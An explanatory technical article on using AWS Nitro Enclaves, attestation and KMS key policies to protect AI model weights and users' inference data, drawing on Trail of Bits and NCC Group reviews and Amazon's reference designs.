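# AWS Nitro Enclaves and the protection of AI model weights and inference

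## What a Nitro Enclave is and how it is isolated

AWS Nitro Enclaves is a feature of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It lets a customer split off some of a rented virtual server's processors and memory into a second virtual machine, called an enclave. The enclave has no disk, login or network connection of its own, and even the customer's administrators cannot look inside while it runs. It can also prove to an outsider which code it is running. Together, these properties make it a candidate for protecting AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it.

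Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor ordinarily needs data unencrypted to work on it. When a company serves a model, the weights therefore sit unencrypted in a server's memory for as long as the model runs, and anyone who gains full control of that server can read them. When it released Nitro Enclaves, AWS (2020) gave the similar example of a healthcare algorithm that must read unencrypted patient records. Until then, customers had protected such data by building separate clusters of servers with few users and little connectivity, which were expensive to run and easy to misconfigure.

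Confidential computing means protecting code and data while a computer processes them, by isolating them in hardware or in a hypervisor (the software that separates the virtual machines on one physical server) and by proving what is running. AWS's *Confidential computing* defines it more loosely, as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to shield code and data from outside access during processing, with no requirement to prove what is running. Under this looser definition, every ordinary virtual server on Amazon's current platform, the Nitro System, already counts as confidential computing with no effort from the customer.

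Amazon distinguishes two kinds of separation. The first keeps the customer's data away from the cloud operator, meaning Amazon and its staff, and Amazon credits the Nitro System as a whole with providing it. The second keeps a sensitive part of the customer's work away from the customer's own administrators and other software, and this is what enclaves are for. Amazon says an enclave has the same level of protection from the operator as a normal Nitro server. An enclave therefore gives a company a new barrier against a rogue engineer on its own staff, but against Amazon it adds only a signed statement of what is running.

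AWS announced Nitro Enclaves in December 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS announces general availability of secure computing EC2 Nitro Enclaves* (2020), and released it on 28 October 2020 in 14 of its Regions, the geographic areas where it runs data centres. At first it worked only on Intel and AMD processors, with support for Amazon's own Graviton processors planned for 2021. It reached every Region on 21 October 2025, as AWS (2025) announced, and customers pay only for the server and any other services they use. The underlying platform is still changing, and *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reported the launch of Nitro V7 on 1 December 2026.

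### Starting an enclave

AWS calls its virtual servers instances, and EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud) is the service that rents them out. The instance from which an enclave takes its resources is the parent instance. Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* gives most of the sequence:

1. An administrator on the parent sets aside a pool of processor cores. An enclave takes whole cores, and core 0 always stays with the parent.
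2. A program on the parent reserves memory for the enclave: at least 64 MiB, in physically contiguous blocks of 2 MiB or 1 GiB. Cores and memory must come from the same NUMA node, a group of cores together with the memory nearest to them. Large servers have two or more such nodes.
3. The enclave image file (EIF) goes into that memory, 8 MiB from the start. It holds a Linux kernel, the kernel's boot command and a ramdisk (a file system that lives in memory) with the application.
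4. The program asks the Nitro Hypervisor to start the enclave. The request travels as a command to an emulated hardware device, which the hypervisor presents to the parent for this purpose. The parent's operating system treats the lost cores and memory as hardware that someone has unplugged.
5. The enclave boots as a virtual machine in its own right, with its own kernel. Its first process sends a single byte back to the parent as a heartbeat, and the parent then knows that the boot has worked.

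The parent supplies the image, so a hostile parent could supply an altered one. The hypervisor therefore signs hashes of the image, and an outsider can compare them with the expected values.

The heartbeat travels over vsock, a local socket between the enclave and its parent. Vsock is the enclave's only communication channel. Two enclaves on the same parent cannot communicate with each other. An enclave's internet traffic has to go through the parent, which can read, alter or drop whatever the enclave and the remote endpoint have not encrypted and authenticated.

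Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviews such systems, assumes in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* that an attacker completely controls the parent, including its kernel. The firm excludes denial of service by the parent, which can shut down its enclaves at any time. An enclave therefore protects secrets, but its availability isn't guaranteed. The firm also advises treating everything inside an enclave as a single zone of trust, because isolation doesn't fix flaws in its code. The enclave runs ordinary Linux, and an attacker who gets in through an application bug or a poisoned software library effectively has access to everything in the enclave.

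Because an enclave has no disk, its files take up memory and are lost when it stops. Trail of Bits notes that the platform has no built-in way to seal data, which means encrypting it so that only the same enclave can open it later. Developers have to build that themselves.

AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* lists the current limits. AWS counts processors in vCPUs. Each vCPU is one hardware thread, and many Intel chips have two threads per core.

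| Matter | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Parent with Intel or AMD processors | at least 4 vCPUs |
| Parent with Graviton processors | at least 2 vCPUs |
| Enclaves per parent | up to 4 |
| Operating system | Linux or Windows on the parent, Linux only in the enclave |
| Storage | none that survives a stop |
| Lifetime | ends when the parent stops; no hibernation |
| Excluded instance types | among others T3, T3a and T4g, several HPC types, the high-memory U types, the largest sizes of C7i, M7i and R7i, and P6-B200 |
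| Excluded locations | Outposts, Local Zones, Wavelength Zones |

The minimum sizes presumably follow from the rule about whole cores, because the parent must keep one core and the enclave needs at least one. In its FAQ, AWS also rules out bare-metal instances, which run without a hypervisor, and instances with a single core. P6-B200 is the most important exclusion in the table for AI, because it has recent Nvidia accelerators. Even when the parent has accelerators, the enclave gets only processor cores and memory.

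### What the hypervisor does and what the hardware does

The Nitro System consists of Nitro Cards, the Nitro Security Chip and the Nitro Hypervisor, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. Nitro Cards are small self-contained computers inside the server that handle storage, networking and management. They are physically separate from the main board, where customers' code runs. One of them, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust. It verifies its own firmware as it boots and then the firmware of everything else. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board, holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has finished checking, and afterwards blocks unauthorised changes to firmware. Last, the Controller loads a signed copy of the Nitro Hypervisor, which divides the cores and memory among virtual machines.

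The isolation between an enclave and its parent therefore depends mostly on the hypervisor. The processor's virtualisation features enforce the division of memory, but the hypervisor sets it up. The Nitro cards and security chip ensure that Amazon's hypervisor is the one running, without checking what it then does with memory. Trail of Bits concludes in its threat model that one has to assume the hypervisor behaves correctly and without malice.

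An enclave also depends on the hypervisor for the time of day. When Trail of Bits started an enclave without the hypervisor's clock, the date was 30 November 1999. An attacker who can turn the clock back may get a program to accept an expired certificate. The platform also provides a hardware source of random numbers, and Trail of Bits recommends that an enclave check whether its kernel is using it.

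AWS argues that the hypervisor can be trusted because it is small. It has no networking code, general-purpose file system, shell or interactive mode, which rules out whole classes of bugs. AWS also argues that even an attacker who broke in would find few tools and no route to the network. This is a reasonable argument that the attack surface is small, but it provides little evidence that the remaining code, which divides memory, is free of errors.

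Amazon makes a stronger claim about protection from its own staff. It says that no mechanism exists for any person or system to log in to the physical servers or read an instance's memory. Staff who maintain a server must use a fixed set of administrative commands, and according to AWS none of these give access to customer data. Wilson (2026) points out in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the company has also written this restriction into its service terms, which makes it a contractual promise as well as a technical one. According to AWS, servers from the Graviton2, AMD Milan and Intel Ice Lake generations onward also encrypt their memory at all times. This encryption is meant to protect against someone who attaches probes to the memory hardware, and Amazon does not present it as a barrier to the hypervisor.

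AWS can replace the running hypervisor while customers' instances continue to run on top of it, barely affected. This lets AWS patch security holes quickly, but it also means that new hypervisor code can be installed underneath a workload that has already started. The claim of "no operator access" therefore depends on which software Amazon will sign and deploy.

### The NCC Group review

Outside evidence for the claim about staff comes mainly from NCC Group, a British security consultancy. AWS hired the firm in the last quarter of 2022, and *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) presented the results on 3 May 2023. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists the seven statements that NCC Group examined. According to these statements, AWS employees cannot log in to the host, reach customer content on encrypted storage, or read encrypted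 network traffic. Administrative commands cannot access customer content, always require authorisation, and are always logged. Hosts run only tested and signed software, and no employee can put code on them directly. NCC Group concluded that nothing in the system undermined these claims "as a matter of design".

The phrase "as a matter of design" is an important qualification. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) explain that they worked largely from interviews with Nitro engineers and Amazon's documents. They did no hands-on testing and did not review in depth how Amazon had implemented any component. The hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, and the physical security of the data centres were out of scope. They state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them, or that the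 production system matches its design.

None of the seven statements concerns enclaves, and the hypervisor was out of scope, so the review doesn't cover the isolation between an enclave and its parent. It does address the concern about replacement software. Redford and Kuan judged that Amazon's development and approval procedures would stop even a malicious insider with operator or developer access from adding unauthorised functions, partly because the people with authority have incentives to prevent it. This is useful evidence about the risk from a rogue employee, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon might do as a company, for instance under a legal order. The report explicitly gives no assurance about later policy changes, whether voluntary or forced. Wilson's slides overstate the review's findings when they describe it as having affirmed all of the Nitro System's security claims.

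### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has since worked on the part that NCC Group left out. The Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in December 2025 and released in 2026, is a small program that only keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), it runs beneath the existing hypervisor and controls the stage-two translation tables. The processor uses these tables to translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into physical memory locations, so whatever controls the tables determines which software can read which memory.

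The hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory to allot and what to run when, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. To access anything that belongs to a virtual machine, it must send a request to the isolation engine, which checks each request before acting. AWS separated the two because the old hypervisor, with its device drivers and business logic, was too complicated to prove correct, while a small engine written for the purpose in the programming language Rust is simple enough to prove correct.

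Amazon's team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by the release. They establish that the engine meets its specification, finishes every request, and never crashes or misuses memory. The specification has to state what stays the same as well as what happens. For example, if a running virtual processor issues a request to switch itself on, the engine must return the error "already on" and leave everything else in the system unchanged.

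Proving confidentiality required a different technique, called noninterference. Two machines that differ only in a private register look identical to an observer who cannot see that register. If they still look identical after both run the same step, the observer has learned nothing about the private value. If the step copies some trace of that value into a public register, the observer can tell the machines apart, so information has leaked. The team proved that steps of the engine keep such pairs indistinguishable, apart from flows of information that the specification permits. They separately proved integrity, which means that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of another.

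The proof covers only part of the engine so far. In an abstract for a 2026 conference on theorem proving, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the core commands for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility commands, and some of the handling of memory faults and other interruptions. The proof does not yet cover PCI devices (the class that includes network cards and accelerators) or the virtual interrupt controller. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi names two assumptions behind the proof, a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, so the theorem would not cover a flaw in the processor itself. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. This would help a good deal, because a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and few people outside Amazon can yet judge whether that specification is right.

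The engine runs only on instances with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. An enclave on an Intel or AMD server gains nothing from it.

It is unclear whether the proof covers enclaves on Graviton5, because no published account says that it does. Amazon Science, Saidi, Mulligan and Chong and colleagues write about virtual machines in general and never mention enclaves. Wilson covers the proof and enclaves on separate slides and does not connect them. There is a decent argument that enclaves benefit anyway, since an enclave is a virtual machine and Saidi describes the engine as the only component that mediates access to the memory of virtual machines. But starting an enclave involves operations that ordinary instances do not need, such as taking memory from a running parent instance, and the hypervisor must also sign the enclave's measurements. Nobody at Amazon has stated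 in these accounts that the verified commands include any of these operations. The safer reading is that the proof strengthens the layer an enclave would run on, but that the enclave feature itself remains unproved.

### The shared cache

Even perfect memory isolation leaves side channels, which are ways to infer a secret from indirect signs such as timing. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the correct first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can recover the password character by character by timing guesses.

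Processor caches can also leak information between programs that share a chip. A cache is a small, fast store for recently used data. An attacker who shares one with a victim can measure which of the attacker's entries the victim has pushed out, and so learn which parts of memory the victim has been using. Each core typically has its own level 1 and level 2 caches, while all the cores of a NUMA node usually share the level 3, or last-level, cache.

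In their paper on *Nitriding*, the browser company Brave's toolkit for building enclave applications, Winter, Giles and colleagues (2022) wrote that the architecture of Nitro Enclaves "prevents side channel attacks". Trail of Bits is more cautious. An enclave takes whole cores, so it never shares a level 1 or level 2 cache with its parent, which removes the basis of most known attacks. But the enclave's cores may well come from the same NUMA node as those the parent keeps. In the worst case, the enclave then shares the last-level cache with the parent and with other enclaves on the same parent. Trail of Bits calls it "debatable" whether an attacker could exploit this in practice, but points to the paper *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*.

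Amazon replies in its white paper on Nitro's security design (AWS, 2024, edition of 15 February) that instances of different customers never share a core at the same time. Some instance sizes can share last-level cache lines, but only "non-simultaneously", and a customer can avoid even that by renting an instance large enough to fill the part of the chip that the cache serves. AWS says all these protections apply automatically to enclaves, because an enclave shares neither cores nor memory with its parent instance.

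Most of the white paper's discussion concerns one customer spying on another, which is a slightly different question from the one Trail of Bits raises. For an enclave, the likely attacker is the parent instance, which runs at the same time, often on neighbouring cores, and can time the enclave's responses with almost the precision of the system clock. The white paper's passage on enclaves does not mention the last-level cache. Using a larger instance does not help by itself, because it keeps other customers out of the cache but not the parent.

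The thorough fix is to give the enclave a whole NUMA node. Core 0 has to stay with the parent, so the customer must rent an instance that spans more than one node, give the enclave all of one node and keep at least some cores on another for the parent. Trail of Bits call this resource-inefficient and costly. They also suggest trying Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which partitions the cache, but they do not know whether someone could change the partition while the enclave is running, which would make it useless. With either fix, the enclave's signed statement would have to include the arrangement so that an outsider could tell it was in place.

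A cheaper precaution is to write the sensitive code so that its pattern of memory access does not depend on the secret. Cryptographic libraries can do this, and they are probably where it matters most for protecting model weights. A cache attack leaks a little information at a time about which memory addresses a program accessed, so it is poorly suited to stealing billions of weights, but it could be enough to recover the short key that decrypts them.

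## How an enclave proves what it runs and receives keys

An enclave needs a key to decrypt a model's weights. The developer can't put the key in the enclave image, because the parent instance loads that image and can read it. The parent also carries everything that enters the enclave later. So an outside service keeps the key and releases it only to an enclave that has proved which code it is running. AWS calls this proof cryptographic attestation.

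A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one byte of the file produces a completely different string. A digital signature can be made only by the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the data and that the data has not changed since.

### The attestation document

The proof begins when a program inside the enclave requests an attestation document through a device called the Nitro Security Module, and the Nitro Hypervisor writes and signs the document (Gonzalez, *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*). According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, nobody can request one from outside the enclave. The hypervisor fills in the measurements of the image from its own records, so a malicious program cannot substitute those of a different image.

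The program can add three items of its own to the document, each up to 1 KiB. The most important is a public key. The enclave generates this key together with a private key, which it keeps in its memory. Anyone who encrypts a secret with the public key knows that only an enclave with those measurements has the private key needed to decrypt it. The parent can copy the document and present it to others, but it cannot decrypt the secrets they send back.

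The second item is a nonce, a random number that the checking party picks for a single request. If the document contains that number, it cannot be a copy of an old one. The third item can hold any data the two sides agree on. The hypervisor also stamps the document with the time. Trail of Bits recommends that users check this timestamp as well as the nonce, and that the enclave reject nonces that are too short.

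The checker needs to know whose key signed the document, so the document includes a certificate for the signing key and a chain of certificates linking it to Amazon's root certificate. The signing certificate expires after three hours, according to Gonzalez. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives the root a lifetime of 30 years and publishes its fingerprint. The checker has to get the root from a trusted source, because a forger could supply a complete chain with a false root. AWS also tells checkers to turn off the usual lookup of revoked certificates. It doesn't explain why, but presumably the three-hour lifetime is meant to make revocation unnecessary.

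### What the registers measure

The measurements are stored in numbered slots called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Two of them concern the parent instance, including one that refers to its IAM role. IAM is Amazon's access control system, and a role is an identity that a person or server can take on, with a set of permissions attached.

| Register | What it measures | What a match establishes |
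| --- | --- | --- |
| PCR0 | kernel, boot command line and all ramdisks | the exact image |
| PCR1 | kernel, boot command line and first ramdisk | the operating system and startup files |
| PCR2 | all the other ramdisks | the application |
| PCR3 | IAM role of the parent instance | a parent with the right role |
| PCR4 | ID of the parent instance | one particular server |
| PCR8 | certificate that came with the image's signature | the signer |

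Amazon's specification of the image format, which Lib.rs (2022) hosts in an edition of June 2024, gives this formula for PCR0:

PCR0 = SHA384(48 zero bytes | SHA384(kernel | command line | ramdisks))

SHA384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output, and the vertical bar joins two strings. The zero bytes are the register's starting value. PCR1, PCR2 and PCR8 use the same formula with different contents in the inner brackets. In PCR3 and PCR4, the role's name or the server's ID follows the zeros without an inner hash. Amazon's build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 when it creates an image, so a developer knows them before the enclave first runs.

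Amazon's user guide describes PCR0 as covering the image file "without the section data", which seems backwards. In both the specification and Trail of Bits' formulas, the hash covers the data in each section but not the section headers.

Files the enclave loads after it boots, such as model weights, don't affect PCR0. To cover them in attestation, a program can hash them into one of the spare registers and then lock that register, which puts the value in every later attestation document. Trail of Bits warns developers to check that a register is locked before relying on it, because a program can still change an unlocked one.

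### Releasing a key, step by step

AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service, keeps master keys in tamper-resistant hardware and uses them on a customer's behalf without releasing them. According to Trail of Bits, KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes of data to encrypt, so it cannot encrypt a model directly. Customers instead use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the model and the master key encrypts the data key.

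Suppose that a company wants only its own serving program to be able to read a model's weights. Putting together the procedures that AWS describes, the process goes like this:

1. A developer builds the enclave image and records the PCR0 that the tool prints.
2. The developer creates a master key in KMS and asks for a data key. KMS returns the data key twice, once in plain form and once in encrypted form. The developer encrypts the weights with the plain copy, deletes it, and stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together.
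3. The developer writes PCR0 into the master key's policy, the document that governs who may use the key and how. The policy now allows decryption only when a request includes an attestation document with that value.
4. The parent fetches the encrypted files, starts the enclave and passes them in. The enclave generates its pair of keys, obtains an attestation document with the public one, and sends it to KMS with the encrypted data key. It also needs ordinary IAM credentials, as any KMS user does.
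5. KMS verifies the document and compares its PCR0 with the policy. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and immediately encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.
6. The enclave opens the reply with its private key and uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

The parent instance handles every message in this exchange but has access only to ciphertext. According to AWS, an ordinary request returns a plaintext data key, but an attested request never does.

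Suppose that an attacker who controls the parent changes one byte of the application. The altered image can still boot, and the hypervisor signs a genuine document for it, but that document contains a different PCR0. At step 5 the signature is valid, but the PCR0 does not match the policy, so KMS does not decrypt the data key and the attacker cannot decrypt the weights.

If the attacker edits the document to restore the old PCR0, the signature no longer matches. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* states that KMS denies a request without the document because the request cannot satisfy the policy's condition. If the attacker copies a recent document from the real enclave, KMS may accept it, but it encrypts the data key to the real enclave's public key. KMS also records the measurements from these requests in CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, so the company can look up which image requested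 the key.

### Approving an image or approving a signer

A policy that requires a specific PCR0 value allows only one image to use the key. Every update to the image, even a routine kernel patch, changes this hash, so someone must edit the policy before the new version can decrypt anything. Anyone with permission to make that edit can also give other code access to the key.

A policy that checks PCR8 allows any image signed by a particular signer. Updates then need no change to the policy, so the company can give fewer people permission to edit it. But the company has to guard the signing key, because a thief could use it to sign a program that leaks the weights, and KMS would accept that program. PCR8 also stays the same across versions signed by the same signer, so an old image with a known flaw can still get the data key.

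An expiry date on the certificate should limit this, since AWS's command for starting an enclave fails once the certificate has expired. But PCR8 is a hash of the whole certificate, so renewing the certificate changes PCR8, and someone still has to edit the policy.

AWS recommends using PCR8 together with PCR3 "for the best flexibility". Trail of Bits lists PCR0 first, with PCR1 and PCR2 as extra protection, and treats PCR8 as the alternative. It also says PCR3 can stop an attacker from running a genuine signed image on their own server, where side-channel attacks might be easier. PCR0 seems the better choice for valuable weights if the serving code changes rarely. For a team that ships new code every day, the constant policy edits that PCR0 requires may be the bigger risk.

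In February 2024, Trail of Bits criticised Amazon's instructions for signing enclave images because they had developers copy the private signing key onto a cloud server without advising them to protect it with a passphrase. The firm preferred signing on an offline machine. Amazon has since fixed part of the problem. AWS's *nitro-cli sign-eif* documents a command that can sign an image with a key in KMS, so the private key no longer has to exist as a file. In August 2026, however, Amazon's main attestation guide still described the older method with an unprotected key file.

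### What a matching hash leaves out

Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. If the approved program has a bug that lets users extract the weights, its PCR0 still matches and KMS still releases the data key. Someone has to review the program before its hash goes into the policy.

The company that built an image knows what its hash stands for, but an outsider has to build the image from published source code and check that all 96 hexadecimal digits of the hash match. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that it gives identical output every time. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they include timestamps and whichever versions of software libraries are current that day.

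Trail of Bits found Nitro images hard to reproduce. Developers usually start from a Docker image, a common format for packaging applications, and Amazon supplies ready-made versions of the kernel, the startup program and the driver for the Nitro Security Module. For version 1.2.2 of Amazon's tool, the firm compared the files installed with the tool, the files in Amazon's public code repository, and files it built from source. The installed kernel matched the one in the repository, but the kernel the firm built was different, probably because of different configuration settings. The startup program and the driver were different in all three sets of files.

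Harmless differences in the build process can also cause this, so it isn't evidence of tampering. But a developer who wants to rule out tampering has to track down every difference, or else trust Amazon's files. The driver is now less of a problem. According to the specification on Lib.rs, it has been part of the standard Linux kernel since version 6.8, so developers can compile it from public kernel source.

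Winter and colleagues designed nitriding so that users could verify the code in an enclave. *nitro-enclaves-eif-build-action* (richardfan1126, 2024) automates the build and is meant to produce identical images. Turnkey combines reproducible builds with enclave attestation, and Trail of Bits (2025) describes its work for the company. Reproducible enclaves are therefore feasible, though Turnkey brought in specialists to get the details right.

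Debug mode gives developers access to an enclave's console output. While it is on, AWS sets every PCR in the attestation document to zeros. A policy that requires a real hash will therefore refuse a debug enclave, but a checker that verifies only the signature would accept it. If developers write the zeros into a policy during testing and forget to remove them, the policy would approve any image running in debug mode.

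### Gaps in the image format

An image file also has a metadata section, which includes details such as the build time and the tools used. Trail of Bits pointed out in 2024 that no PCR covers this section, so anyone who handles the file can change the metadata without affecting the measurements. The firm couldn't think of a realistic attack, but recommended against basing any security decision on the metadata. Amazon's specification, published a few months later, confirms that the hypervisor checks only that the section exists.

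PCR0 also doesn't record where one section ends and the next begins, because the hash leaves out the section headers. Bytes could move from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits called this "a ticking pipe bomb" but found no way to exploit it. Checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well would catch the change, since each covers only one side of that boundary. The June 2024 specification keeps the same formula. Amazon may have kept it because a new one would alter the measurements of every existing image and break the policies that specify them.

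Trail of Bits also found that Amazon's public tool for inspecting an image file reads the file differently from the closed-source hypervisor, so it can report measurements that differ from those the hypervisor signs. The firm recommends building images from source, or running them and getting the measurements from the hypervisor.

### Gaps in KMS requests and policies

In August 2026 Trail of Bits examined the exchange between enclaves and KMS. Its main finding was that the attestation document isn't tied to the rest of the request. KMS accepts a document for up to five minutes and ignores its nonce, so a hostile parent can attach a genuine document to a different request during that time. The parent still can't read KMS's response, but it may be able to confuse the enclave by passing it the response to a request the enclave never made.

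The enclave can prevent this by opening its own connection to KMS over TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites, with Amazon's certificate built into the measured image. The parent then cannot alter the traffic. AWS describes such a connection as "not absolutely required" in its guidance on attesting to outside services, but Trail of Bits considers it necessary if the parent might tamper with messages. The firm also recommends including the full identifier of the expected master key in the image and checking it against each reply. These measures probably don't protect against Amazon insiders, because the TLS connection most likely ends before it reaches the hardware that holds the master keys.

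An attacker who can swap stored files might also make the enclave load the wrong data key and model. KMS can prevent this with an encryption context, a label that must match at encryption and decryption, provided the enclave chooses the label itself. The label doesn't stop someone who has permission to encrypt new data under the master key, because that person can create a valid data key and encrypt a model with it. Trail of Bits therefore advises withdrawing that permission once setup is complete.

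Perhaps the most worrying finding comes from Trail of Bits, which found vulnerabilities in the C library that Amazon provides for enclaves to communicate with KMS. The firm reports that an attacker on the parent could use them to exploit the enclave. Attestation does not prevent this, because the vulnerable library is part of the approved image. Trail of Bits tells developers to use other libraries, but Amazon's attestation guide, as of August 2026, pointed them to this one.

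Key policies can fail even when the cryptography works. The permissions granted by a policy's statements add up, so a strict statement for the enclave does not limit a broader one. Trail of Bits gives an example in which one statement ties decryption to PCR0 and another grants the whole AWS account full access to the key. Any role in the account whose own IAM policy allows it can then decrypt without an enclave. Naming a specific role instead of the account, or explicitly denying everyone else, fixes this.

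This mistake is easy to make because the permissive statement is the default. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, AWS adds it to every key that a customer creates through the API without specifying a policy, and the console's default policy includes it too. AWS does this to make customers less likely to lock themselves out of their keys.

AWS also warns that key administrators can change the policy to give themselves permission to use the key. An enclave can therefore keep the weights from the people who run the servers, but not from the people who manage the keys. Trail of Bits suggests requiring multi-factor authentication for critical key operations, which makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't stop a dishonest administrator.

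Amazon does not appear to have published a response to the August 2026 findings.

### Promising that a policy won't change

A company protecting its own secrets can inspect its own key policy, but a customer who hands data to the company is in a harder position. The customer can rebuild the image, check the attestation document and confirm that the right code is running, but an insider at the company may still have permission to use the same master key without going through the enclave.

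Trail of Bits describes a partial solution. The developer puts a hash of the approved key policy into the enclave's code and publishes the policy alongside it. Before using the key, the enclave fetches the current policy from KMS and compares the hashes. But an insider could change the policy after the check, so the policy also has to forbid everyone from changing it.

KMS normally checks that a new key policy won't lock everyone out of managing the key. AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* describes a setting that skips this check and warns that using it raises the risk of the key becoming unmanageable. If a policy that no one can change requires a specific PCR0 value, no later version of the program can use the key, so if the program turns out to have a security hole, the company can't give a patched version access to the old data.

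Even then the policy isn't permanent, because AWS Support can restore access to a key that nobody can manage. AWS documents this for cases where a company deletes the only user with access. A reply on Amazon's customer forum, in *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, adds that AWS first confirms that the key is inaccessible and takes extra steps to prevent abuse. Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, describes how an administrator whom the policy deliberately excludes could pass those checks and take over the key, and argues that resets should not be possible at all.

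Most customers would probably disagree with him, since a lost key means lost data. But outsiders can rely on a promise that a key policy is immutable only if AWS support refuses to change it. Trail of Bits doubts that AWS would check whether a key belongs to an enclave system before resetting its policy.

A public log of all KMS policy changes would at least let customers notice them. Browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates, but Trail of Bits knows of none for KMS policies. If data doesn't need to be stored, a customer can avoid the problem by encrypting it directly to the public key in the attestation document, because no key policy governs that key. The enclave loses the matching private key when it stops, so this doesn't work for data that must survive a restart.

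## Running a model inside an enclave, and where large models need something else

Private inference means running a trained model without exposing either the weights or the users' data. Users can encrypt their questions to a language model directly with the enclave's public key, but stored weights need a KMS key. Amazon has published two designs for running language models in enclaves, and each protects either the weights or the users' data, but not both.

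### Amazon's healthcare design

In *Building zero trust generative AI applications in healthcare with AWS Nitro Enclaves*, AWS describes a setup for two parties that don't trust each other. A model publisher doesn't want its customers to copy the weights, and a healthcare organisation, such as a hospital, doesn't want patient records to leave its AWS account. The enclave runs in the hospital's account and serves MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google with 4 billion weights, using llama.cpp, an open-source program that can run language models on CPUs.

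The model is stored encrypted in S3, Amazon's storage service. After the enclave starts, it obtains the data key from KMS through attestation, decrypts the model and loads it into llama.cpp. The hospital's staff can then send questions. A small program on the parent instance passes text questions to the enclave over vsock. For a scan, someone uploads the image to S3, which triggers a function that converts the image to text characters and queues the result. A second program on the parent takes it from the queue and passes it to the enclave.

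AWS describes encryption for the weights but none to hide questions from the parent instance. The parent therefore handles questions and answers in plain text, and its programs write both to a database as an audit trail. AWS says customers can process sensitive data "entirely within the Nitro Enclave", but this overstates the design, which keeps the weights from the hospital without keeping patient data from the hospital's own administrators.

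A hospital that trusts its IT staff may accept that. Its data stay in its own account, and the enclave can reach the network only through the parent instance, which the hospital controls. If the parent forwards the enclave's traffic only to KMS and S3, and the hospital restricts which storage the enclave can write to, the publisher's code has little opportunity to send records to the publisher.

AWS says the project is for education and demonstration only. Its enclave runs in debug mode so that developers can watch the logs. This sets every PCR to zero, so the key policy can't be checking the real measurements when KMS releases the data key. The project also puts the publisher and the hospital in a single AWS account. For real use, AWS recommends separate accounts and a licensing system that lets the publisher revoke a customer's access.

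### The earlier Leidos design

An earlier design, described in *Large language model inference over confidential data using AWS Nitro Enclaves* (Miles, d'Aliberti and Kovba, 2024), had the opposite gap, because it encrypted the question and the answer but left the model readable on the parent. The three worked at Leidos, an American technology contractor, and developed the design with AWS. Their chatbot encrypts each question with KMS and sends it to a web server on the parent, which passes it to the enclave over vsock. The enclave decrypts it, runs a small open model called Bloom 560m, and encrypts the answer with KMS. KMS limits the size of the data it can encrypt, so this only works for short questions and answers.

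The developer saves the model on the parent and builds it into the enclave image, so the parent's administrator can copy it. That was harmless because the model was public. The image's measurements also cover the model, so a user can tell which model is answering. The healthcare design loads the weights after booting, so it would need a spare register to prove which model is running.

The questions also look less well protected than Miles and colleagues suggest. Their sample code puts the chatbot's temporary AWS credentials in the request unencrypted, next to the encrypted question. The chatbot then decrypts the answer with the same role's credentials and no attestation document. The key policy in the post would deny that call, because it allows decryption only with the enclave's measurements. A working version has to let the chatbot's role decrypt without attestation. Unless something else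 restricts that role, the parent's administrator can then copy the credentials and decrypt the questions too. The post recommends HTTPS for the web server, but that doesn't prevent this, because the encrypted connection ends on the parent.

### A request that stays private from end to end

Neither post contains a complete design, but one can be built from existing pieces. The weights can be handled as in the healthcare design. To send a question, the user's software first requests an attestation document from the enclave, with a fresh nonce. It verifies the document and takes the enclave's public key from it. The software then encrypts the question with a one-time key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both. The enclave encrypts its answer with the same one-time key. This avoids the KMS size limit and leaves no standing credentials for the parent to steal.

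The table shows who can see what, assuming that the model's owner, the user and the parent's administrator are separate parties.

| Step | Model owner | User | Parent's administrator | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted weights wait in storage | the weights, which it already has | nothing | ciphertext and its size | ciphertext and its size |
| Ciphertext crosses vsock | nothing | nothing | ciphertext | nothing, on Amazon's account |
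| KMS releases the data key and the enclave decrypts the weights | a log entry with the enclave's measurements | nothing | the data key in encrypted form | the plain data key exists inside KMS hardware, where Amazon says no employee can read it |
| The encrypted question arrives | nothing | the question and the attestation document | ciphertext, its length, time and sender | ciphertext, its length and time |
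| The model runs | nothing | nothing | how long it takes | nothing, on Amazon's account |
| The encrypted answer returns | nothing | the answer | ciphertext, its length and time | ciphertext, its length and time |

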